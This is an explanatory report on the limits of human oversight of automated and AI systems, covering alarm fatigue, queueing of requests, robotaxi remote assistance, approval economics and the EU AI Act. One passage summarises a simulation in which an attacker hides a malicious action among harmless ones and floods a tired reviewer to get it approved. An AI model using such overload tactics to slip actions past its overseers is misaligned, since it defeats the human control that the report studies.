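Here p is the base rate, the share of all cases that are true events. The system classifies 90% of cases correctly, but six in seven alerts are false because there are 49 harmless cases for every true event. If half the cases were true events, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 89%. A developer who tests with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can therefore report a much higher positive predictive value than the system will have on a real ward.

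At three minutes each, the 114 alerts take 5.7 hours, including 4.9 hours on false alarms. The table shows what happens when the hospital moves the threshold, assuming the scores of true events and harmless cases follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The last column assumes that staff have two hours a day for alerts, enough for 40, and handle them in no particular order.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Positive predictive value | Hours needed | True events found in two hours |
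|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 214 | 8% | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 10% | 114 | 14% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 3% | 42 | 28% | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| 40% | 0.9% | 17 | 48% | 0.8 | 8.0 |

When staff have only two hours, they find the fewest true events at the most sensitive setting. Sorting alerts by score would help, because staff would reach the most likely ones first, but they can sort only alerts that have already arrived.

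If staff had unlimited time, the choice of sensitivity would depend on how much harm a missed event causes. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% finds two more events a day and takes five more hours of work, or two and a half hours per additional event. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend catching a stroke, but too much for a duplicate invoice.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Most hospital monitor alarms are false. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues published a month of alarm records from intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms that experts reviewed, 89% were false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 paper that puts invalid alarms at 85 to 99.4% of all clinical alarms, and an older review that reports up to 350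 alarms per intensive care bed per day.

Staff who hear mostly false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. If 14% of alerts were true, a nurse who did this would answer only two of the 16 true alerts. Real nurses should do better, because they can often tell from the patient which alarms are plausible. But in a 2015 study by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues, nurses filmed in a children's hospital took longer to respond after a run of alarms that had needed no action.

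People with "alert fatigue" may ignore alerts because they have learned that most aren't useful, rather than because they are tired. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in electronic records. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and repeated reminders made them less likely still. Busier clinicians were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of a newly introduced alert didn't fall over time. Conklin and colleagues similarly describe security analysts who rationally learn to ignore kinds of alert that usually have a harmless local explanation. This saves them a lot of time, but they can miss a real attack that sets off one of those alerts.

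High override rates are weak evidence of alarm fatigue because most of the overridden alerts may be false. A 2006 review found that doctors override 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. If 14% of alerts are true, a clinician who judges every alert correctly will override 86% of them. To show that staff are ignoring alerts they should act on, a hospital has to check what happened to the patients whose alerts were true. Similarly, high approval rates are weak evidence of careless approval, since most of the approved recommendations may be correct.

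AI prediction can still produce mostly false alerts. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were true. Epic has since revised the model. To find out whether a newer system is better, a hospital should measure the system's positive predictive value on its own patients, at the threshold it plans to use.

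### Alarm limits in process control

Refineries and chemical plants have had numerical limits on alarms for decades. In July 1994, the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had an explosion after hours of disturbance in the plant. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every five seconds for each of them.

The American standard for alarm management, ISA-18.2, treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in one. These numbers come mostly from industry experience, and no one has shown that performance collapses at 12 alarms an hour.

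By this benchmark, the 114 alerts in the example would be acceptable if they were spread over 24 hours, at about five an hour. One person receiving them all in an eight-hour shift would get 14 an hour, which is too many. An intensive care nurse with two of the San Francisco beds would get 16 an hour on average.

The comparison makes the hospital look better than it should in one respect, because ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response. Engineers are supposed to review each of a plant's alarms and remove any that need no action. They also group alarms that share a cause and add short delays, so that an alarm sounds only if a reading stays abnormal. Delays would work in hospitals too. Matthias Görges and colleagues calculated in 2009 that waiting 19 seconds before sounding an alarm would eliminate 67% of the alarms that staff in one intensive care unit ignored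 or could do nothing about. The wait uses up 19 seconds of the time budget, which matters little if the nurse has minutes to respond but is a serious loss if the patient has stopped breathing.

### Fan-out

Sometimes one person supervises several AI systems that each need help now and then. The number of systems that one person can supervise is called fan-out. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way of calculating it for robots:

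fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If a robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 1.5 minutes of help, fan-out is 20 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 14.3, so one person can look after 14 robots, helping one while the other 13 work.

This works only if each robot needs help just as she finishes with the last one. In practice, several need help at once and some have to wait. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula in 2008:

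fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They identified three reasons for waiting: requests queue behind one another, the person needs a moment to reorient when she switches systems, and sometimes she hasn't noticed that a system needs her attention. If these delays add three minutes to each request, fan-out in the example falls from 14.3 to 20 ÷ 4.5 + 1 = 5.4.

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, accounting for waiting time cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could handle by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused the most waiting, so a faster interface alone would have left much of the delay. The prediction fell by 36% even for highly automated drones that needed a person only in exceptional cases.

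### Waiting in a queue

A simple queue shows how quickly waiting times grow. Suppose requests arrive at random, the time each takes also varies at random (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and one person deals with them in order. Then:

mean wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × mean time per request

Ten systems that each need help every 20 minutes produce a request every two minutes. If a request takes 1.5 minutes, utilisation is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75%, and the mean wait before the person starts on a request is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 minutes.

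| Systems | Utilisation | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 0.9 min | 0.6% |
| 8 | 60% | 2.3 min | 4% |
| 10 | 75% | 4.5 min | 14% |
| 12 | 90% | 13.5 min | 46% |
| 13 | 97.5% | 58.5 min | 83% |

Going from ten systems to 12 triples the wait. A manager could easily overload the person, because at 90% utilisation she still has six free minutes an hour and appears able to take on more. She needs that free time because requests bunch together. With 14 systems, work arrives faster than she can do it, and under these assumptions the queue grows without limit.

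The time a request spends waiting counts towards human response time. If each system had a time budget of ten minutes, a person with 12 systems would exceed it nearly half the time, however well she handled each request.

#### Where the model fails

The table is too pessimistic for systems that stop and do nothing until they get help, because a stopped system can't make another request. If each system works for an average of 20 minutes after each visit, the mean wait is only 1.7 minutes with ten systems and 2.5 minutes with 12. Even with 20 systems, the queue doesn't grow without limit. The mean wait is about nine minutes, and each system is stopped 35% of the time. The simple formula suits systems that keep working and making requests while an earlier request waits.

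The wait also depends on how much handling times vary. If every request took exactly 1.5 minutes, the mean wait with ten systems would halve to 2.3 minutes. If most requests were quick but a few were very long, so that the standard deviation was twice the mean, the mean wait would be 11.3 minutes. Sending the long cases to a colleague can therefore shorten the queue more than speeding up the routine ones.

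People also differ from the servers in a queueing model because their speed depends on the work. If switching between systems costs 30 seconds of reorientation, each request takes two minutes instead of 1.5, and utilisation with ten systems rises from 75% to 100%. Someone who sees a long queue may also hurry and check less, which would keep waiting times acceptable but lower her detection rate.

A sensible limit on utilisation is therefore well below 100%. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people redirected up to 16 simulated missiles and performed worse once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. That figure comes from one task and may not transfer to others. Utilisation can also be too low, since a person with almost nothing to do loses track of what is happening.

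### Robotaxis

Remote assistance for driverless taxis is the clearest commercial case of one person helping many AI systems. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives the most recent published staffing figure. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. By June the fleet had grown to 3,500, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). With the same number of people on duty, that would be one for every 50.

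Elsewhere, each operator covers fewer vehicles. The website Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, and that the company Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025. But these ratios are hard to interpret without a description of the job. Waymo's staff answer specific questions from the cars, whose software can reject their advice. They don't watch the vehicles continuously, and a person who had to watch 43 live video feeds would miss most of what happened.

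Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own. They probably do, but the ratio is also compatible with frequent requests for help. Suppose each request takes one minute and Waymo keeps its staff busy 60% of the time. Seventy people could then answer 42 requests a minute. The cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute, so they could request help roughly every nine miles without overloading anyone.

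*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a 2026 inquiry that asked seven US companies how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to answer. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate utilisation or say whether a ratio is safe.

Waymo can assign more cars per person than the single-person table suggests if its staff share one queue. When one person handles 1.5-minute requests at 90% utilisation, requests wait an average of 13.5 minutes. In a pool of 70 people at the same utilisation, the average wait is about four seconds, because somebody is free about 70% of the time and, when nobody is, one of the 70 soon finishes. Pooling reduces situation awareness, since the person who answers has probably never seen that car or street before.

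#### When everyone needs help at once

Pooling works when requests are independent. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Many confirmation requests arrived at about the same time, which created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

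A rough calculation shows how suddenly a team with spare capacity can fall behind. Suppose 70 people can answer 70 requests a minute from cars and normally receive 42, which leaves 40% of their time free. If the rate doubles to 84 for half an hour, the backlog grows by 14 a minute and reaches 420. The last car in the queue then waits six minutes, probably in the middle of a junction. Once the rate returns to normal, the team needs another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

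The requests also affected one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard when the software treats each car as a separate problem, and answering requests in order of arrival could make matters worse.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" and didn't think the cars' software had failed (Fortune, 2025). Cummings, now at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for remote assistance. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests to remote staff. A flood or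 an earthquake might cause a different surge in requests, so an operator also needs spare staff to call in and a safe way for cars to wait.

Remote assistants need to be accurate as well as fast. According to the senator's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Assistants under pressure to clear a queue are presumably more likely to make such mistakes, although the published account doesn't show that this one was hurried.

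### Security operations centres

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's computers for attacks, receive many alerts even though real attacks are rare. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They couldn't deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false. The survey came from Vectra AI, which sells software to reduce alerts, and the numbers are the analysts' own estimates, but they are plausible as orders of magnitude. At three minutes each, 4,484 alerts would take 224 hours, or 28 people working eight-hour shifts.

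Adding staff on that scale is rarely realistic, so most centres use software to decide which alerts a person sees. Conklin and colleagues propose also taking into account how busy that person is. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who runs the combat systems and also monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices. Some of the network's alerts need action that the crew can't take at sea, and some never clear. The proposed system would estimate the crew's workload from information the submarine already records. For instance, tracking more than 15 nearby vessels or making three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high workload. The system would hold back low-value alerts when workload was high, but would lower the threshold for showing alerts whenever the submarine was connected to the outside world and so easier to attack.

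This avoids putting sensors on the crew, but nobody has tested whether the estimates predict how well a sailor reviews alerts. The approach also risks hiding the alert for a real attack. Conklin and colleagues would keep every hidden alert for later audit and occasionally make the sailor review a sample.

In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, sending a person every action was less safe than sending her only some. The reviewer began to tire after 25 reviews, and 57% of dangerous actions got through when software sent her all 125 actions, compared with 42% when it sent her 64% of them. In another simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. It got past the tired reviewer 40% of the time when the software sent her most of the routine actions, and never when it sent her about a quarter of them. An attacker can therefore deliberately create the kind of surge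 that a queueing model treats as random.

### AI agents at work

Office workers who use several AI agents now have a similar problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 study of the company's own workforce, concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person.

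Whether that 80% is a serious waste depends on how much harm the waiting does. A stopped robotaxi blocks a street, while a stopped coding agent does little harm unless someone needs its work soon. To keep every agent busy, a company would need people sitting idle and ready to answer, and their time is much more expensive than an agent's. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 80% may also include time when someone has left a session open over lunch.

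The reading-time estimates are harder to dismiss. Wilmers and colleagues assumed a speed of 250 words a minute and estimated how long an employee would need just to read a week's output from their own agents.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
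| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 9% of the output. Much of it is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, but checking code takes longer than reading prose. If she read a random 9%, she would find about 9% of isolated mistakes. She has to rely on automatic tests and other agents to check the rest, and choose carefully what to read herself.

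Choosing which request to handle first is difficult when agents signal urgency badly. One engineer in the study compared them to small children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Suppose a fifth of the requests in the queue with 12 systems are urgent. If the person can recognise the urgent requests and deal with them first, those requests wait an average of 1.6 minutes and the others wait 16.5. If every request looks urgent, the average wait is 13.5 minutes for all of them. Accurate labels therefore cut the wait for urgent requests by almost 90% without more staff or faster work.

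Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and is highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. Some have an agent that sorts other agents' requests, or one that reviews another agent's output. These tools also require attention. Employees have less time for them, since the median employee's meeting time has risen 20% in a year, partly because the company has grown.

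Anthropic sells these agents and encourages its staff to use them for as much as possible, so few other workplaces will have ratios like these yet. But the problem extends beyond one company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way groups of agents can fail.

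An agent that sorts requests also needs a threshold for deciding which ones to pass on. If it passes on too many, the employee is no better off, and if it passes on too few, an urgent request may go unseen until something breaks. Its designer can measure the first problem by counting the requests it passes on, but to measure the second, someone has to regularly check a sample of the requests it held back.

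## When a person should approve, monitor or override an AI decision

A person's check on an AI decision is worth having when catching wrong actions in time prevents more harm than blocking or delaying right ones causes. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) weighed such gains and losses to decide whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. Their method uses expected value, the average result over many cases. The analyst has to know how common failures are, how often the person and the automation each miss one or raise a false alarm, and what right and wrong decisions are worth.

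### A rule for prior approval

A designer can adapt this method to prior approval by adding a cost for delay. The rule needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that an AI action is wrong
- C, the harm a wrong action does
- c, the detection rate
- f, the share of right actions that the person wrongly blocks
- B, the cost of blocking a right action
- D, the cost of delay for each action, including the person's time

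If the AI system acts alone, the average loss per action is pC. If a person has to approve each action, the average loss is

p(1 − c)C + (1 − p)fB + D

Prior approval pays when the second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

pcC > (1 − p)fB + D

Suppose an AI agent changes records in a company's live database. One change in 100 is wrong and does $100,000 of harm. A reviewer wrongly blocks 3% of the right changes at a cost of $500 each, and every review costs $200 in delay and staff time. Review therefore costs an average of 0.99 × 0.03 × $500 + $200 = $215 per change. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the wrong changes, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, would prevent an average of $136 of harm per change, so the company would do better without review. At a detection rate of 60%, she would prevent $600. Review is worth its cost if she catches more than 21.5% of the wrong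 changes.

Delay accounts for $200 of the $215. If the company halved the delay, even the reviewer with the 13.6% detection rate would be worth having, provided she didn't save the time by reading less.

The detection rate should count only mistakes that nothing else would have caught. In Anthropic's trial, the automatic check missed only six of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers stopped. Adding human approval after such a check would have raised the detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points. That increase is worth $6 per change in the database example.

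Designers rarely know C exactly, but they can work out how large it must be for approval to be worth its cost. With these figures and a detection rate of 60%, approval is worthwhile for changes that could do more than about $36,000 of harm. If the detection rate is 13.6%, that threshold rises to $158,000.

Expected value also treats one loss of $100 million as equal to 1,000 losses of $100,000. A company that could survive only the smaller losses should give the large one extra weight. For this kind of reason, Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other decision criteria.

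### Vetoes and monitoring

With a veto, the person has to notice the error and also stop it before the AI system acts:

c = chance of noticing the error × chance of acting within the time budget once she has noticed

A supervisor may see at once that something is odd and still be working out what it is when the deadline passes.

Suppose the database agent announces each change and then waits. The supervisor notices 60% of the wrong changes, and her response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Waiting costs $2 a second, and the other figures stay the same.

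| Wait before the agent acts | Responses in time | Detection rate | Net gain per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 8% | 5% | $28 |
| 20 s | 50% | 30% | $253 |
| 30 s | 79% | 47% | $403 |
| 50 s | 97% | 58% | $466 |
| 120 s | 100% | 60% | $345 |

The best wait is about 50 seconds. After that, the company bears more delay for almost no extra protection. The table assumes the supervisor is looking at the screen. If she is in a meeting, her chance of noticing is close to zero however long the agent waits. Requiring prior approval would instead hold the change until she came back.

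A person who monitors a system that acts continuously must overcome the same two difficulties, without an alert to show when to look. Monitoring therefore suits problems that develop slowly and look abnormal on a display. It is a poor defence against a single wrong action that takes effect immediately.

### Automatic systems that override people

Sometimes nobody can act in time, and the best design lets a machine overrule the person. Fighter pilots occasionally fly into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. Older systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns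 control to the pilot. By 2021 the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

The main danger was an unwanted pull-up, for instance during a low attack run. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The system waits until later than an alert pilot would normally pull up. A pilot who hasn't acted by then probably isn't going to, so waiting avoids most unnecessary interventions. Pilots can also override the system. The problem was unusually easy in one respect, because the ground is mapped and the right action is nearly always to climb. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, pilots had to fight an automatic system that was acting on false data from a single faulty sensor.

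Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 after an air traffic controller and an automatic system gave one of the crews opposite instructions. The controller, working alone at two workstations in Zurich, noticed late that a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the Boeing's system told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the automatic instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

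The two automatic systems had coordinated their instructions so that one aircraft would climb while the other descended. The controller couldn't see those instructions, and the rules at the time were inconsistent about whom a crew should obey. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system when its instructions conflict with a controller's. Thirty-six seconds is enough time to fly a manoeuvre but not to settle who is in charge, so designers have to settle that in advance. They should also consider how a human override might break the coordination between systems, because overruling one of two cooperating systems can be worse than ignoring both.

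### People who override correct decisions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that people sometimes override accurate AI output because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. When blocking a right decision does as much harm as allowing a wrong one, and delay costs nothing, the approval rule reduces to

f < pc ÷ (1 − p)

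If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor catches half of its errors, her overrides reduce the total number of errors only if she overturns at most 2.6% of its correct decisions. In 1,000 cases she would fix 25 errors, and overturning 3% of the correct decisions would introduce 28 or 29 new ones. This assumes that she always chooses the right answer when she catches an error.

In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI usually helped when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was better.

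People can also be right to override an AI system. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had shown staff incorrect risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family and could see when a score didn't fit. An override is therefore most likely to help when the person knows something the AI system doesn't, such as what a patient has just said. An employer can check whether overrides help by having staff record the reason for each one and later comparing the outcomes.

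### How much of a decision to automate

A person who might have to take over also needs to stay able to do so. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but situation awareness got worse and people performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

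More automation is better overall unless failures are common or very harmful. Suppose it raises routine performance by 10 points and lowers performance during failures by 40. It then improves average performance as long as failures make up less than 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20% of cases. If each point matters 100 times as much during a failure, the limit drops to about 0.25%.

Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear control-room study found no such trade-off, but Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that it hadn't properly tested for one. Jamieson and Skraaning have also questioned whether levels of automation are much use to designers, since a control room mixes many automatic functions at different levels. In later work they argued that researchers define "automation failure" too loosely. In a typical experiment, the automation suddenly stops or gives wrong advice, while real accidents often involve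 automation that works as designed in a situation its designers hadn't foreseen.

Both sides may be right about the people they studied. Most users of AI agents lack the training, written procedures and colleagues that nuclear operators have, so the student experiments are probably the closer comparison. A designer can't predict the size of the effect in a particular system from either set of studies and will have to test that system with its own users.

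### AI triage in breast screening

An AI system can also decide which cases get more human attention while people keep the final decision. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

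The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and then found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

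The 80% figure follows from the other results, because AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers. AI support also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The trial met its goal of showing that AI support is not appreciably worse for interval cancers. The headline claim that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% is much less certain. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, and a rough 95% interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more.

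These results fit the approval rule. A second radiologist takes as long to read a low-risk mammogram as a high-risk one but has far fewer cancers to catch, so the hospitals removed the second reading for low-risk mammograms. At least one person still read every mammogram, so the trial provides no evidence that AI could screen alone. The trial also introduced triage and marks on the images together, so their separate contributions to the gain are unknown. Screening is a favourable case because a delay of a day or two does little harm, whereas a ward nurse with 28 minutes couldn't get a second opinion so easily.

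### Human authority at the expense of accuracy

Expected value measures only outcomes. Some people would give a person authority over a decision even where this makes outcomes slightly worse, so that someone is responsible, so that people can contest decisions, or so that one flaw can't affect every decision at once.

#### Responsibility

If an AI system wrongly denies someone treatment, many people think a person should have to answer for it. Sterz and colleagues link this responsibility to effective oversight. They argue that a supervisor is effective only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and intends to reduce the risk. The first three conditions are also enough to make her morally responsible.

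The conditions also show how a company can name someone as responsible who isn't. Someone with ten seconds to judge a complicated action doesn't know enough about it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, which undermines her self-control. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she takes the blame for a system she barely controls. In these cases the responsibility lies mostly with whoever designed the arrangement, even if the supervisor has an approval button.

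#### Contestability

People affected by a decision may want someone who can listen to them and change it. EU data-protection law gives them the right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. This requires a person to step in after the decision, when somebody objects, but not to approve every decision beforehand.

Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and 300 people appeal, including 100 with wrong decisions. If staff review only the appeals, they can give each case far more time than if they review all 10,000 decisions, and one case in three is wrong instead of one in 50. But they miss the other 100 wrong decisions, and the people affected may not know that they can appeal. The office could find some of these errors by also reviewing a random sample of decisions.

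#### Errors that every copy shares

Copies of one AI system all make the same mistakes, unlike a group of radiologists. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of a certain failure in any week. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital fails each week, and ten failing in the same week would be extremely unlikely. If the failures instead come from a flaw in an AI system that all the hospitals use, there is a 1% chance each week that all 100 fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but 100 failures in one week could leave no hospital able to help the others, so the harm C is larger for shared errors than for isolated ones.

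People who all rely on the same AI lose much of this diversity, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did when they adopted the agent's preferences. A second AI system would help only if it made different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Independent human judgement is probably most useful when people decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, since these cases can reveal a shared flaw.

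#### The critics' reply

Sterz and colleagues also summarise the case against human oversight, much of it from the legal scholar Ben Green. Companies often introduce AI because human experts make mistakes, then appoint the same experts to supervise it. A human reviewer who catches little may make a flawed system look acceptable. Green, who analysed 41 policy documents, wants institutions to show that people can supervise AI before relying on them to do so.

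This is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every decision, but a weaker one against giving people authority over the whole system, such as the power to suspend it, change its rules or reverse its decisions on appeal. People in those roles have time to think, and each of their decisions affects many cases.

### Designs that give people more time

A designer who finds that supervisors are too slow can often change the deadline.

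#### Reversible actions

If people can undo an action, the deadline moves from the moment the AI system acts to the moment the harm becomes permanent. The database agent could mark records as deleted and keep them for a week. Suppose somebody notices half of the wrong changes during that week, and undoing one costs $1,000. These are the average losses per change:

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
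| Agent acts alone | $1,000 |
| Prior approval, 13.6% detection rate | $1,079 |
| Prior approval, 60% detection rate | $615 |
| Agent acts alone, changes reversible for a week | $505 |

Making the decision reversible works better here than even a good reviewer, because it removes the review delay and gives everyone who uses the records a chance to spot a mistake. This works only if someone is likely to notice the mistake. Some actions also can't be undone, such as injecting a drug or sending a message that a customer has already read.

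#### Safe holding states

A safe holding state is one in which the system can wait without doing harm while a person decides. An infusion pump might keep to the previous dose, and a car might pull over. Waiting still has drawbacks, but they are much smaller than those of a rushed decision. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing AI agents. A supervisor needs both, because she can do nothing useful if nobody can stop the agent safely.

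Stopping isn't always safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, robotaxis that waited for answers during San Francisco's power cut blocked traffic, and an agent interrupted while moving files may leave some missing from both the old and new locations. Designers therefore have to define a safe way for the system to wait at each stage of the work.

#### Staged authority

An AI system can make small or clear-cut decisions on its own and need a person's approval for the rest. A pump might adjust a dose by up to 10% on its own but need approval for any larger change. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has a single answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people and AI were more accurate together when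 the person could choose only from that set.

The organisation can extend the system's authority as its record improves, although this takes more evidence than it may seem. If a system takes n actions without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ n, so it takes 3,000 flawless actions to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. That assumes somebody would have noticed every error. If supervisors notice only a share c of them, the limit becomes

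upper limit on the error rate = 3 ÷ (n × c)

If supervisors detect only 13.6% of errors, finding none in 3,000 actions shows only that the true error rate is below about 0.7%. Poor supervision can therefore make a system look ready for more authority than it should have.

#### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation takes over more of the work when a person is busy and returns it when she has time. In a 2007 experiment, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell had people control simulated drones and gave them extra help when signals from the brain, heart and eyes indicated high workload. The participants did better than when the same help came at random times.

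The approval rule suggests how the level of help should change with the reviewer's workload. When the database reviewer is fresh and catches 60% of errors, it makes sense to send her changes that could do more than $36,000 of harm. If a heavy workload cuts her detection rate to 20%, the threshold rises to about $107,000, and it rises further if a queue makes each change wait longer. But she would then be reviewing the most dangerous changes when she is least likely to catch errors. Until she has caught up, it would be better to hold those changes or send them to a colleague.

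Adaptive automation can also confuse people about who is doing what. A nurse who thinks the system is handling routine dose changes, when it has just handed them back to her, may leave them undone. Letting her switch the automation on and off avoids surprises but gives her another task when she is busiest. A reasonable compromise is for the system to offer help, announce every change of responsibility, and wait before handing work back.

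### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include some that affect people's jobs, education or access to services, and some built into regulated products. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Developers can measure something that corresponds to each ability the text requires for oversight.

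| What the supervisor must be able to do | What a developer could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Detection rate |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Overreliance |
| Interpret the output correctly | Errors in explaining what an output means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Share of right and wrong outputs overridden |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | Human response time, and the state the system ends up in |

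The second column is not in the law. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum response time. Someone can also be fully aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong answer.

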